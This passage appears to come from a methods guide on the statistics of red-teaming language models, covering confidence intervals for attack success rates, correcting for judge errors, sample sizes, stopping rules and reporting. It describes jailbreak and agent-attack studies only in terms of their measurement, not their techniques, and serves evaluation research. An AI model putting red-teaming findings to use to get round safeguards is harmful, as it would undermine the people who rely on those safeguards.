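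| Method for 80 successes in 20 × 10 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson, treating the runs as independent | 33.5% to 46.9% |
| Clustered standard error | 24.5% to 55.5% |
| One score per prompt, with the t multiplier | 23.0% to 57.0% |
| Bootstrap of whole prompts | about 25% to 56% |
| Beta-binomial model | about 27% to 57% |

The four methods that allow for clustering nearly agree here, so an interval based on one score per prompt is good enough. That interval is inadequate when nearly all the runs end the same way. If all 200 runs had failed, every score would be zero, and the clustered, one-score and bootstrap intervals would have zero width.

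In that case, a cautious researcher can count prompts instead of runs. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 16.8% for 0 in 20 prompts, compared with 1.8% for 0 in 200 runs. The 16.8% limit applies to the share of prompts that would succeed at least once in ten runs. The success rate of single runs can't be higher than that share, so the limit holds for it too. The same caution applies to DeVilling's ten control sessions, which had four requests each.

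### Five seeds are not five samples

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue in *The Great Pretender* that published attack success rates ignore much of the randomness in attacks and judges. They tested four attacks on five open models and repeated each attack with five different random seeds. They report Wilson intervals, and their appendix gives the sample size as 5,000 (1,000 prompts times five seeds).

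For an observed rate of 50%, the Wilson interval for 5,000 independent trials is 48.6% to 51.4%. If the correlation between seeds were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the interval would be 47.6% to 52.4%. Even if the seeds agreed completely, the interval would be about 2.2 times as wide as the first one, so treating the trials as independent would matter little for differences of 10 points or more.

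The main text of the paper by Monteuuis and colleagues refers to an evaluation set of only ten prompts, so one changed result moves the rate for a single seed by ten percentage points. Ten prompts and five seeds make 50 trials, and the Wilson interval for 25 successes in 50 is 36.6% to 63.4%. If all five seeds gave the same result on each prompt, the data would amount to 5 successes in 10, and the interval would be 23.7% to 76.3%. For one attack configuration, rates differed by as much as 50 points from seed to seed, which Monteuuis and colleagues attribute partly to the small set of prompts. More seeds would show how much the attack varies on those ten prompts, but not how well it would work on others.

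### Wording that every trial shares

A clustered interval estimates the variation between clusters, so it leaves out the effect of anything that is the same in every trial. One example is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent 520 harmful requests to seven open models, with and without a system prompt telling the model to be cautious. They also added or removed a fixed piece of instruction text.

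One attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 22% of requests with the cautious system prompt and 31% without it. The Wilson interval for the first rate, 18.8% to 25.9%, does not include the second. The effect of the system prompt also depended on the attack. On one Mistral model, removing the system prompt raised one attack's success rate from 8% to 17% but lowered another's from 15% to 8%. The instruction text had a much larger effect. The success rate on one version of Zephyr was 96% with the text and 0% without it.

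Machado and colleagues compared the configurations with Mann-Whitney tests, which treat the two sets of responses as independent even though both came from the same requests. This usually makes the tests conservative, so it doesn't cast doubt on the differences they found significant. Rerunning a configuration seems to change the success rate much less than rewording the prompt does. The same Llama 2 configuration appears in three of the paper's tables with rates of 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2%, and chance variation between runs could easily produce these differences.

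An interval computed from trials under one system prompt describes the attack only under that prompt. To generalise to other system prompts, researchers have to test several and treat the trials under each one as a cluster. With only three or four, they can see whether the wording matters but can't estimate with any precision how much the success rate varies between wordings.

### Correcting for judge errors

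The judge's mistakes change the rate itself. Its sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it marks a true success as a success, and its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it marks a true failure as a failure. If the true rate is p, the judge will report successes at the rate

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

The first term counts the true successes that the judge catches, and the second counts the failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Solving for p gives

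p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the judge in the invented study has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The corrected attack rate is (0.40 − 0.05)/0.85 = 41.2%, and the corrected control rate is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5.9%. The table shows how the two kinds of error add up, in percentage points.

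| | Attack arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rate | 41.2 | 5.9 |
| True successes the judge misses | −4.1 | −0.6 |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Observed rate | 40.0 | 10.0 |

The two errors nearly cancel in the attack arm. In the control arm, false positives make up almost half of the observed rate, because nearly all the trials are failures and the judge can mistake any of them for a success. Even if the model never complied with a control prompt, this judge would report at least one success in ten controls 40% of the time. The one control success in the invented study could therefore easily be an error. With so few trials, the researchers can settle this by reading the response.

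If the observed rate is lower than the judge's false-positive rate, the correction gives a negative number. An observed 3% would become −2.4%. Researchers should then report an estimate of zero, with an interval, because false positives alone could explain all the observed successes.

When the judge makes errors at the same rates in both arms, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, or 0.85 here, so the errors make a real effect look smaller but can't create one. Correcting for them raises the estimated difference from 30 to 35.3 points and the rate ratio from 4 to 7. It also widens Newcombe's interval for the difference from (−4.1, 49.5) to (−4.8, 58.2) points. The interval still includes zero, so the correction doesn't make the result significant.

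### Errors that differ between the arms

Attacks often change the style of a response as well as its content, which can cause judging errors. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, found responses that only translated the request back into English. Suppose the true success rate is 10% in both arms and the judge catches 90% of true successes in both, but it wrongly counts 25% of failures as successes in the attack arm and only 5% in the control arm. The observed rates would then average 31.5% with the attack and 13.5% without it.

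The attack has no effect but appears to raise the success rate by 18 percentage points. With 100 trials in each arm, Pearson's test would give a significant difference in about 87% of studies, by a normal approximation. Larger samples would make this false result more common. Researchers should therefore check the judge separately in each arm, using people who don't know which arm a response came from.

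### How uncertainty about the judge widens the interval

Researchers usually estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Suppose they label 100 responses, and the judge is right on 36 of 40 true successes and 57 of 60 true failures. These counts give the 90% and 95% used above, but the Wilson intervals are 76.9% to 96.0% for sensitivity and 86.3% to 98.3% for specificity. If the labelled responses are separate from the study's trials, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

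√(Var(q) + p² × Var(Se) + (1 − p)² × Var(Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1),

where each Var is the estimated variance of that quantity. In the attack arm, the standard error is 8.9 points for the observed rate and 10.5 for the corrected rate if the judge's error rates are known exactly. Uncertainty about those error rates raises it only to 10.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from having 30 trials.

Uncertainty about the judge's error rates matters more in a large study. With 1,000 control trials and an observed rate of 10%, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.1 points if those error rates are known and 3.3 points if they are estimated from the 100 labelled responses. More trials could not reduce the second figure below 3.1 points, but more human labels could. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, so a researcher who wants a precise control rate needs many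 labelled failures.

The formula is a normal approximation and works poorly when the corrected rate is close to zero. A simulation can draw q, Se and Sp from beta distributions based on the counts, apply the correction to each draw and take the middle 95% of the results, with negative values set to zero. Neither method accounts for errors in the human labels or for differences between the labelled responses and those in the study.

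### When only the judge changes

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge can matter. They used Garak, an open-source program that attacks a model and automatically scores its responses, to run 25 categories of attack on three models. They used up to 100 prompts per category and repeated each run three times. They scored the same responses with both Garak's default judges, most of which follow fixed rules such as matching keywords, and the language model Grok 4.1.

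The two sets of verdicts disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. The disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. The paper counts about 23,000 responses, but the models ran at temperature zero, so the three runs of each prompt were probably close to copies. They may not have been identical, since Monteuuis and colleagues found that repeated answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero matched exactly only 58.5% of the time. Disagreements this large would be clear even with a third as many responses.

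Erez and colleagues then used a third judge, GPT-5.2, as a reference for the 22 categories. Garak's judges agreed with it on 72% of responses and Grok 4.1 on 89%, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. A majority vote of three language models agreed with the reference on 88.1% of responses, slightly less than Grok 4.1 alone (89.3%).

The paper reports that attack success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. For each category, it calculates a range by adding and subtracting the share of responses on which Grok 4.1 and the reference judge disagreed. This share is the largest possible gap between the two judges' success rates, which would occur only if every disagreement went in the same direction. The range is not a confidence interval, because it doesn't depend on the number of trials and has no stated coverage.

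A judge's false positives and false negatives partly cancel in the measured attack success rate. The paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with the reference judge on 93% of them. The judge had 10 false positives and 4 false negatives, so the success rate based on its labels was only 3 points higher than the rate based on the human labels.

Seven of the ten false positives came from two attack categories, which suggests that a judge's error rates depend on the type of attack. A single correction for all 25 categories would therefore be unreliable. But 200 labels provide only eight per category on average, which is too few to correct each category separately. Even a judge that labeled all eight correctly could have a true accuracy as low as 63%, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit.

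## How many prompts are needed?

How many prompts are needed depends on what the researchers want to find out. About 90 are enough to estimate one success rate to within ten percentage points, and 64 can be enough to show that a strong attack beats a control. Showing that a 1% failure rate has halved takes more than 9,000 prompts. These figures assume independent trials.

### Estimating one rate

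If half of n trials succeed, the 95% Wilson interval extends 0.98/√(n + 3.84) on either side of 50%. The table gives half the width of the interval, in percentage points, for observed rates of 50% and 10%.

| Trials | Observed 50% | Observed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 19.3 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| 30 | 16.8 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

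Researchers don't know the observed rate in advance, but the interval is widest at 50%, so a plan based on 50% provides enough trials whatever the rate turns out to be. A half-width of h requires 0.96/h² − 3.84 trials, which is 93 for ten percentage points and 381 for five. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials.

An interval that is narrow in percentage points can still be wide relative to a low rate. With 10 successes in 100, the interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the observed rate.

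### Detecting a difference

Suppose each arm has n trials, the true rates are p₁ with the attack and p₀ without it, and p̄ is their average. Pearson's test finds a significant difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 times the standard error under the null hypothesis, √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). If the attack works, the observed gap varies around p₁ − p₀ with a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/n). In 80% of studies, it will be no more than 0.84 of these standard errors below p₁ − p₀. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold for significance:

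1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) = (p₁ − p₀) − 0.84 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/n).

Solving for n gives the usual formula, which appears in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

For true rates of 40% and 10%, this is (1.200 + 0.483)²/0.09 = 31.5, or 32 prompts in each arm. Researchers who plan to use Fisher's exact test need more, because it rejects less often. *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design*, a paper on vaccine studies, gives a continuity correction associated with the statistician Joseph Fleiss. For equal arms it is

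n_c = (n/4) × [1 + √(1 + 4/(n(p₁ − p₀)))]²,

which raises the requirement to 38.

The table applies both formulas to smaller gaps. The last column gives the exact power of Fisher's two-sided test for arms of 30 and 10, as in the invented study.

| True rates | Prompts per arm | With continuity correction | Power with 30 attack trials and 10 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 32 | 38 | 36% |
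| 30% and 10% | 62 | 72 | 15% |
| 20% and 10% | 199 | 219 | 2% |

The invented study's design would therefore miss a fourfold increase in the success rate about two-thirds of the time. The result is significant only with at least 10 attack successes if no control trial succeeds, 15 if one does and 19 if two do. Using the less conservative N−1 chi-square test instead of Fisher's test raises the power only from 36% to 41%. Adding 20 controls, for 30 in each arm, would raise the power of Fisher's test to about 67% by the continuity-corrected formula.

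*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the rule that halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample if the variance stays the same. Here, reducing the gap from 20 points to 10 raises the requirement from 62 prompts to 199, about 3.2 times as many, because lower success rates also have lower variance.

An uneven split needs more trials in total. For rates of 40% and 10%, with three attack trials for every control, the first formula gives 66 attack trials and 22 controls. The total is 88 trials, compared with 64 for an even split.

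### Paired designs and several models

In a paired study, the number of prompts also depends on how many pairs are discordant. Write ψ for the expected share of discordant pairs and δ for the difference between the two rates. The number of pairs that McNemar's asymptotic test needs for 80% power is approximately

N = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ².

With success rates of 40% and 10%, δ is 0.3. If every request that succeeds in the control also succeeds with the attack, ψ is 0.3 and the study needs 24 pairs, or 48 trials. If the outcomes in the two arms are unrelated, ψ is 0.42 and the study needs 35 pairs, or 70 trials, which is slightly more than two independent arms would need. Pairing therefore saves trials only if the same requests tend to succeed in both arms, but it always reduces the number of requests to write, because each one is used in both arms.

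The free program G*Power can do this calculation for the exact test. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that users enter the share of discordant pairs and the odds ratio, which is the number of pairs favouring one arm divided by the number favouring the other. With 24 pairs and every discordant pair favouring the attack, the exact test has 77% power and the mid-p version has 89%.

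The number of prompts needed per arm grows more slowly than the number of models tested. A Bonferroni correction for five models replaces 1.96 with 2.58 in the formula for independent arms, so distinguishing rates of 40% and 10% requires 48 prompts per arm instead of 32, and ten models require 54 per arm.

Comparing every model with every other requires a much larger sample. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 observations per comparison, the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power was 0.28 standard deviations before correcting for multiple comparisons and 0.48 after. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after the correction would take about three times as many observations.

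### Bounding a rare rate

Kaur calculates how many trials without a failure a developer needs as evidence that a model almost never produces a certain harmful output. If the true harm rate is 1%, the probability of no harmful outputs in n independent trials is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at 299 trials. Kaur calls a clean result from a model with that harm rate a false certification. Keeping the probability of false certification below 5% takes 2,995 trials at a harm rate of 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. These requirements are close to 3 divided by the harm rate, as the rule of three implies.

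To pass such a test reliably, a model must be much safer than the 1% threshold suggests. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail at least once in 299 trials 78% of the time. To have an 80% chance of no failures, a model would need a true rate below about 0.075%. A developer can instead allow one failure, but would then need 473 trials to keep the same 5% risk.

Detecting an improvement at these rates takes far more trials. To show with 80% power that a safeguard has halved a 1% harm rate, researchers need about 4,670 prompts per arm for a two-sided test, or 3,679 for a one-sided one. Kaur estimates the power of eight test sets by simulation, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test would detect the halving 22.6% of the time with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% of the time with HarmBench's 400. Even with the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, power is only 59.3%. A benchmark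 that is far too small to compare two models can still be big enough to bound one model's rate. For example, 520 clean trials are ample to rule out a 1% harm rate.

Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If the harm rate must be either 1% or 0.5%, each clean trial is slightly more probable under the lower rate, and 458 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of that rate by ten. A regulator who starts with even odds and thinks deploying the worse model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 clean trials. Unlike the 299 figure, these requirements depend on prior odds, the relative harm of each mistake and a specific alternative rate, all of which people can reasonably dispute.

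All of Kaur's calculations assume that trials are approximately independent. If the prompts instead come in families of ten rewordings, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, multiplying 299 by the design effect of 1.9 gives about 570 prompts. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate for counts of zero and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives 43 families, or 430 prompts. By either method, 299 prompts are too few, because correlation makes it more likely that a test will show no successful attacks.

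Independence also affects what counts as a trial. If an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would be a campaign that shares nothing with the first, run by another person or with a different random seed.

### Adding prompts until the result is significant

A team that gets a p-value of 0.124 from 40 trials may be tempted to run ten more, test again, and continue until the p-value falls below 0.05. Each test gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result, and the team keeps the first one it gets. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the error grows when two treatments are equally good and researchers test at regular intervals:

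| Planned number of tests | False-positive rate if each test uses 0.05 | Level per test that keeps the overall rate at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.0075 |

With no limit on the number of tests, a team is certain to get a false positive eventually. Pocock's figures are for normally distributed measurements, but yes-or-no outcomes behave similarly. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-positive rates above 8% with two tests and above 11% with four. Stopping at the first significant result also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the team stops when the observed gap is unusually large.

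Researchers can avoid the extra false positives by fixing the number of tests in advance and using the stricter level in the last column. Pocock illustrates this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five tests planned at a level of 0.0158. By the fifth test, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one combination and 31 of 59 to the other. The p-value was about 0.04, so the difference was not significant under the stopping rule, although it would have been in a single test at the end. Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

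The O'Brien-Fleming rule makes early stopping much harder and leaves the final test almost unchanged. With five tests, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first test and 0.041 at the last. The rule suits a team that expects to finish the study but wants to be able to stop early if the effect is overwhelming. In the A/B testing paper, adding one early test under this rule raised the maximum sample from 500 per arm to at most 519.

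Other methods let researchers test after every trial without fixing the number of tests in advance. They use an e-process, a running score that starts at 1 and whose expected value never exceeds 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *CELEUS* (2026) explains that a researcher who rejects the null hypothesis once the score reaches 1/α has a false-positive rate of at most α, however often she checks the score. For a 5% level, the score must reach 20.

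If the developer claims that the attack succeeds 20% of the time, the researchers might choose 40% as the alternative before they start. Each success is twice as likely under the alternative, so it multiplies the score by 2. Each failure multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the developer is right, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. After 12 successes in 30 trials, the score is 2¹² × 0.75¹⁸ = 23.1, and the researchers can reject the claim.

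Being able to stop at any time weakens the evidence. A score of 23.1 is equivalent to a p-value of 0.043, compared with 0.0095 from the test that fixed the sample at 30. Researchers who know they will run exactly 30 trials should therefore use the fixed-sample test.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its stated coverage only if the sample size is fixed in advance. They construct confidence sequences, which are intervals updated after each trial. With 95% confidence, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true rate at once, so a researcher can stop after any trial.

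Researchers can also stop when an estimate is precise enough, whatever the result. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops collecting data when a Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when more data barely narrows it. In nine test evaluations with about 2,000 planned trials each, the software would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed no score by more than 2.2 percentage points.

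Those savings came from running 200 items ten times each, so researchers should not expect them in a study of 30 prompts. The software's default rule for low rates also matters for red teaming. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times its actual width, because an early run of failures can make a rare success look impossible. None of the nine evaluations had a rate low enough to trigger this rule, although Pilditch tested it separately.

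### Power calculated after the study

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate power from the effect they observed and conclude that the study was too small. In *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, Schmidt, Heimel and Cui (2025) show that this "observed power" only restates the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a higher p-value corresponds to less. The invented study's design has 36% power if the true rates are 40% and 10%. That figure is useful when deciding whether to use the design, but after 40% and 10% have been observed, it adds nothing to Fisher's p-value of 0.124.

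Observed power can also mislead by making a large enough study look too small. Schmidt and colleagues compare two medical results that both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. In one, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.39 to 1.91, so the study was too small to rule out large effects. In the other, the 95% interval runs from 0.99 to 1.01, so the study was large enough to rule out any effect that matters.

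*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether language models' forecasting errors spread to human forecasters, reports "only 23% power at the observed effect size". That figure follows from the estimate, 0.023, and its standard error, 0.025. The 95% interval, −0.027 to 0.073, is more useful because it shows which effects remain possible. The paper also reports 80% power to detect an effect of 0.063, which is a legitimate description of the study's sensitivity because it does not depend on the observed effect.

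### New prompts or more repetitions

Once researchers have set the total number of trials, they have to choose between adding prompts and running each prompt more times. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 attacks 50 times each against GPT-4o, or 19,200 trials in all. They chose the number of attacks using the Wald formula, n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.05² ≈ 384, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points for the average success rate.

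The 50 repetitions were meant to estimate each attack's own success rate and compare similar attacks. They helped less with estimating the average. If the correlation between runs of one attack were 0.23, the median in Feng and colleagues' data, the repetitions would have cut the margin of error from 5 points to about 2.5, while running 19,200 different attacks once each would have cut it to 0.7.

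Freenor and colleagues chose 50 runs mainly to save computing time, and report that more runs made a negligible difference to each attack's estimated success rate. But for an attack that works half the time, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points after 50 runs and 5.0 after 100. Fifty runs are enough to separate attacks that rarely work from those that usually do, but not to rank attacks with similar success rates.

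Repetition makes more sense when prompts are expensive to write. If a new prompt costs c_p, each run costs c_r and the correlation between runs is ρ, the best number of runs per prompt for estimating the average is

m = √((c_p/c_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.23, the best number of runs per prompt is about six when writing a prompt costs as much as ten runs, and about two when it costs as much as one. If the prompts already exist, researchers should run each one once before repeating any.

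*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested whether to repeat questions or add new ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using all the available questions before varying the wording.

Repeated runs are more valuable when comparing two models on the same questions, because the shared question difficulty cancels out and the remaining variation is mostly random variation between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which more responses per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

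Repeated responses also help to classify individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority verdict on three responses matched it 95% of the time.

Even new prompts add little if they are variants of a few originals. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many maths problems from each template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the benchmark-wide score only 51% of the time, because they treated the problems as independent.

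Qiu recommends estimating the correlation within sources from earlier results or a pilot, using it to predict the standard deviation for each way of dividing a fixed number of problems among sources, and picking a division that meets the team's target. In one example, the target is a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 problems. Fifty templates with two problems each give 3.9 points, while 20 templates with five each give 6.4. If the team has only 20 templates, doubling the problems per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by about 2%.

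A pilot to estimate the correlation needs several problems from each of at least 15 sources. Qiu's pilot used 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to plan, so such a pilot is worthwhile only if the team reuses the estimate. The correlation varies widely between benchmarks, and was 0.74 for maths templates but about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. These figures may not apply to red-teaming prompts, so a team that writes ten variants of each request has to measure the correlation in its own data.

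## What should a published result contain?

Few papers that report attack success rates analyse them statistically. Machado and colleagues examined 40 papers on language model safety from 2022 to 2025 and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse the rates. Their appendix gives a stricter figure of about 5%, because two of those four papers used statistics for something else, one to study privacy leakage and the other to measure agreement between annotators. The remaining two calculated precision and recall, which measure classifier performance. If that summary is right, none of the 40 tested whether its attack success rates differed by more than chance would explain.

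*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 227 newer papers that used a language model as the judge to compare systems. Of these, 91% named the judge but only 39% gave its version, and 70% stated the number of test items. Between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, and at most a fifth said whether they had repeated the evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found statistical testing in only 16%. These surveys count different things (Anand counts a standard deviation as reporting uncertainty, for example), so they don't show whether practice is better outside safety research.

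### Two versions of one result

A paper on the invented study might summarise its result like this:

> The attack quadruples harmful answers.

A sound version takes a few more sentences:

> The model complied with 12 of 30 attack prompts (40%, 95% Wilson interval 24.6% to 57.7%) and 1 of 10 control prompts (10%, 1.8% to 40.4%). The attack arm's rate was 30 percentage points higher (95% Newcombe interval −4.1 to 49.5; two-sided N−1 chi-square test, p = 0.083). With only ten control trials, these data do not establish that the attack works. Each prompt ran once, in a randomly assigned arm, and one judge scored all 40 responses.

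The first version presents a factor of four as fact, although the interval for that ratio runs from 0.6 to 27. It also describes the answers as harmful, although the judge was used only to label whether the model complied.

Readers can recompute every other number from the counts. Rates of 40% and 10% could come from arms of ten trials, where Newcombe's interval for the difference is −8 to 60 percentage points, or from arms of a thousand, where it is 26 to 34. The interval for each arm shows how uncertain that arm's rate is. With ten trials per arm, the control rate could be as high as the attack arm's observed rate. The difference needs its own interval because comparing the two arms' intervals is not a valid test of the difference.

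Readers need the name of the test because the standard tests give p-values from 0.079 to 0.172 for these counts. The name also lets them check whether the test suits the design. Pratap and colleagues, for example, used unpaired tests on paired data. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), guidance on evaluating software engineering systems built on language models, recommends using tests that fit the design and reporting intervals and effect sizes as well as p-values.

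If a paper reports p = 0.083 without the size of the control arm, a reader can't tell whether the attack is useless or the study was too small to detect a good one. The control arm's success rate can also change how a reader judges an attack. Nguyen and colleagues report results for requests sent without any attack. On Vicuna, the judge that checked whether answers were specific and convincing counted 12 successes in 50 for those requests, but only 3 in 50 for one of the attacks.

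A full report also describes the judge's version, instructions and errors. Machado and colleagues compared their judge with three human raters on 52 responses and report a kappa of 0.885, where 1 means perfect agreement. That figure can't be used to correct a success rate, because it doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. The 52 responses also came from only one of the study's seven models. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers language models that screen research papers, recommends reporting complete confusion matrices, which count each kind of right and wrong verdict. Researchers should report those four counts for each arm of a red-teaming study.

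A published result should state settings such as the limit on response length, because two studies with different limits could report different rates for the same behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that measured attack success falls as responses get longer. They suspect the judge is making errors, since extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless.

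### Why percentages need counts

With 30 trials, the only possible success rates are multiples of about 3.3%, so a reported 42% must be a mistake or have a different denominator. Psychologists use the same check, called the GRIM test, on published averages.

The check can show which denominator is right. The caption of Anand's table of disclosure rates gives a sample of 92 papers, but the text gives 227. All six percentages in the table match a whole number of papers out of 227, and none matches one out of 92, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

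Checking which denominators fit the reported rates can also expose an error in a single figure. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that checks each action an AI agent tries to take. For one group of attacks on one model, it reports a success rate of 0.06%. The other rates for that group all fit a denominator of 180, where one success is 0.56%. A rate of 0.06% would need more than 1,500 trials, so it is most likely a typing error. The discrepancy doesn't affect the defence's rank, because three other defences scored zero.

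When a paper omits counts, readers may not even be able to tell whether an attack raised or lowered the success rate. In a column headed as percentages, Machado and colleagues list Vicuna at 8 with one attack and 0.57 without it. If both figures are percentages, the attack raised the rate. If 0.57 is a fraction, the attack lowered the rate from 57% to 8%. The same column contains 0.09 and 0.14, which can't be percentages because one success in 520 prompts is already 0.19%. The published p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ also strongly favours the second reading, for which Pearson's test would give about 10⁻⁶³, compared with a few in a billion for the first. This comparison is rough because the published test used five-point harm scores rather than successes.

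Reporting counts also lets readers spot totals that disagree. DeVilling's main table has 116 refusals in the 120 image requests that followed the trigger, but the breakdown by time has 39, 51 and 27, which add up to 117. The total of 116 is probably right, because the breakdown by prompt agrees with it. If so, one of the time periods has one refusal too many. The p-value for a change over time would be between 0.43 and 0.94, depending on which period it is, so the error doesn't alter the conclusion.

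### What to decide before the first run

A dated plan, posted where readers can find it, shows which choices the researchers made before they saw any results. It should fix:

- the requests, the number in each arm and the method of assigning them;
- the model version, settings and number of attempts per request;
- the judge, its instructions and the responses that people will check;
- the grounds for excluding a trial;
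- the main comparison, its test and interval, and the other tests in the same family;
- the number of trials, or the rule for stopping.

Exclusions are easy to overlook. Suppose the researchers in the invented study reread their requests after the run and decide that the one control request that succeeded was badly worded. Without it, the result is 12 of 30 against 0 of 9, and the p-value falls from 0.083 to 0.024. The request may be faulty, but the researchers had a reason to look for faults in it and not in the nine that failed. To avoid this bias, they can have someone who hasn't seen the results review all 40 requests, then report the analysis with and without the exclusions.

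Li and colleagues fixed the protocol, sample and code in advance for one of their experiments. An automated attacker had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 cases, stopping work on a case once it succeeded. It succeeded in 21 cases without the defence and in none with it. The paper gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 11.4% for the success rate with the defence.

The paper's description of the sample also shows which combinations that interval applies to. Li and colleagues checked 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and found that in 375 of them the goal required an action the user had not authorised. They drew the 30 cases only from these combinations, ten from each of three task areas. The defence exists to block unauthorised actions, so the interval doesn't apply to the other 254 combinations.

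Researchers can depart from a plan if they say so. Li and colleagues disclose that an earlier analysis used the first 40 rows of each results file instead of the 40 cases they had selected. They withdrew that analysis and report both the old count of completed tasks (65 of 280) and the corrected count (84 of 280).

### Timeouts and unscored trials

Some trials never produce a verdict, because the connection fails, the model returns nothing or the judge's answer is unreadable. Suppose three of the 30 attack trials and two of the ten controls time out, and the rest give 12 successes in the attack arm and one in the control arm. Dropping the timeouts gives success rates of 44% and 12.5%. But if every trial had finished, the attack arm could have had 12 to 15 successes and the control arm one to three, so the p-value could range from 0.027 to 0.58.

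How to count a timeout depends on what the study measures. A study of how a deployed system behaves can count a timeout as a failed attack, because the attacker got no answer. A study of the model itself should leave timeouts out, because an unreliable connection would otherwise make the model look safer. Either way, researchers should choose the rule in advance, report the number of missing trials in each arm, and give the highest and lowest success rates that the missing trials allow.

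A published result should also state its rule for retries. When ChatGPT reported a rate limit, DeVilling tried again and recorded the final outcome. This is reasonable because the model had not yet answered, but retrying after a refusal would give the attacker an extra attempt.

Li and colleagues have unusually complete reporting rules. For every rate, they record the number of successes, valid trials, invalid trials and technical failures. A timeout counts as a technical failure only after a fixed number of retries, and a broken trial never counts as a success for the defence. If no trial was eligible for a measure, they report the measure as not applicable instead of zero. They move any result with more than 5% technical failures from the main tables to an appendix and give the causes of the failures there.

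That 5% limit is too loose for rates near zero. If 190 of 200 trials finish and none of them is a success, the ten missing trials could raise the rate from 0% to 5%, and many of the success rates reported for the defence are below 5%.

### Saying which results are only descriptive

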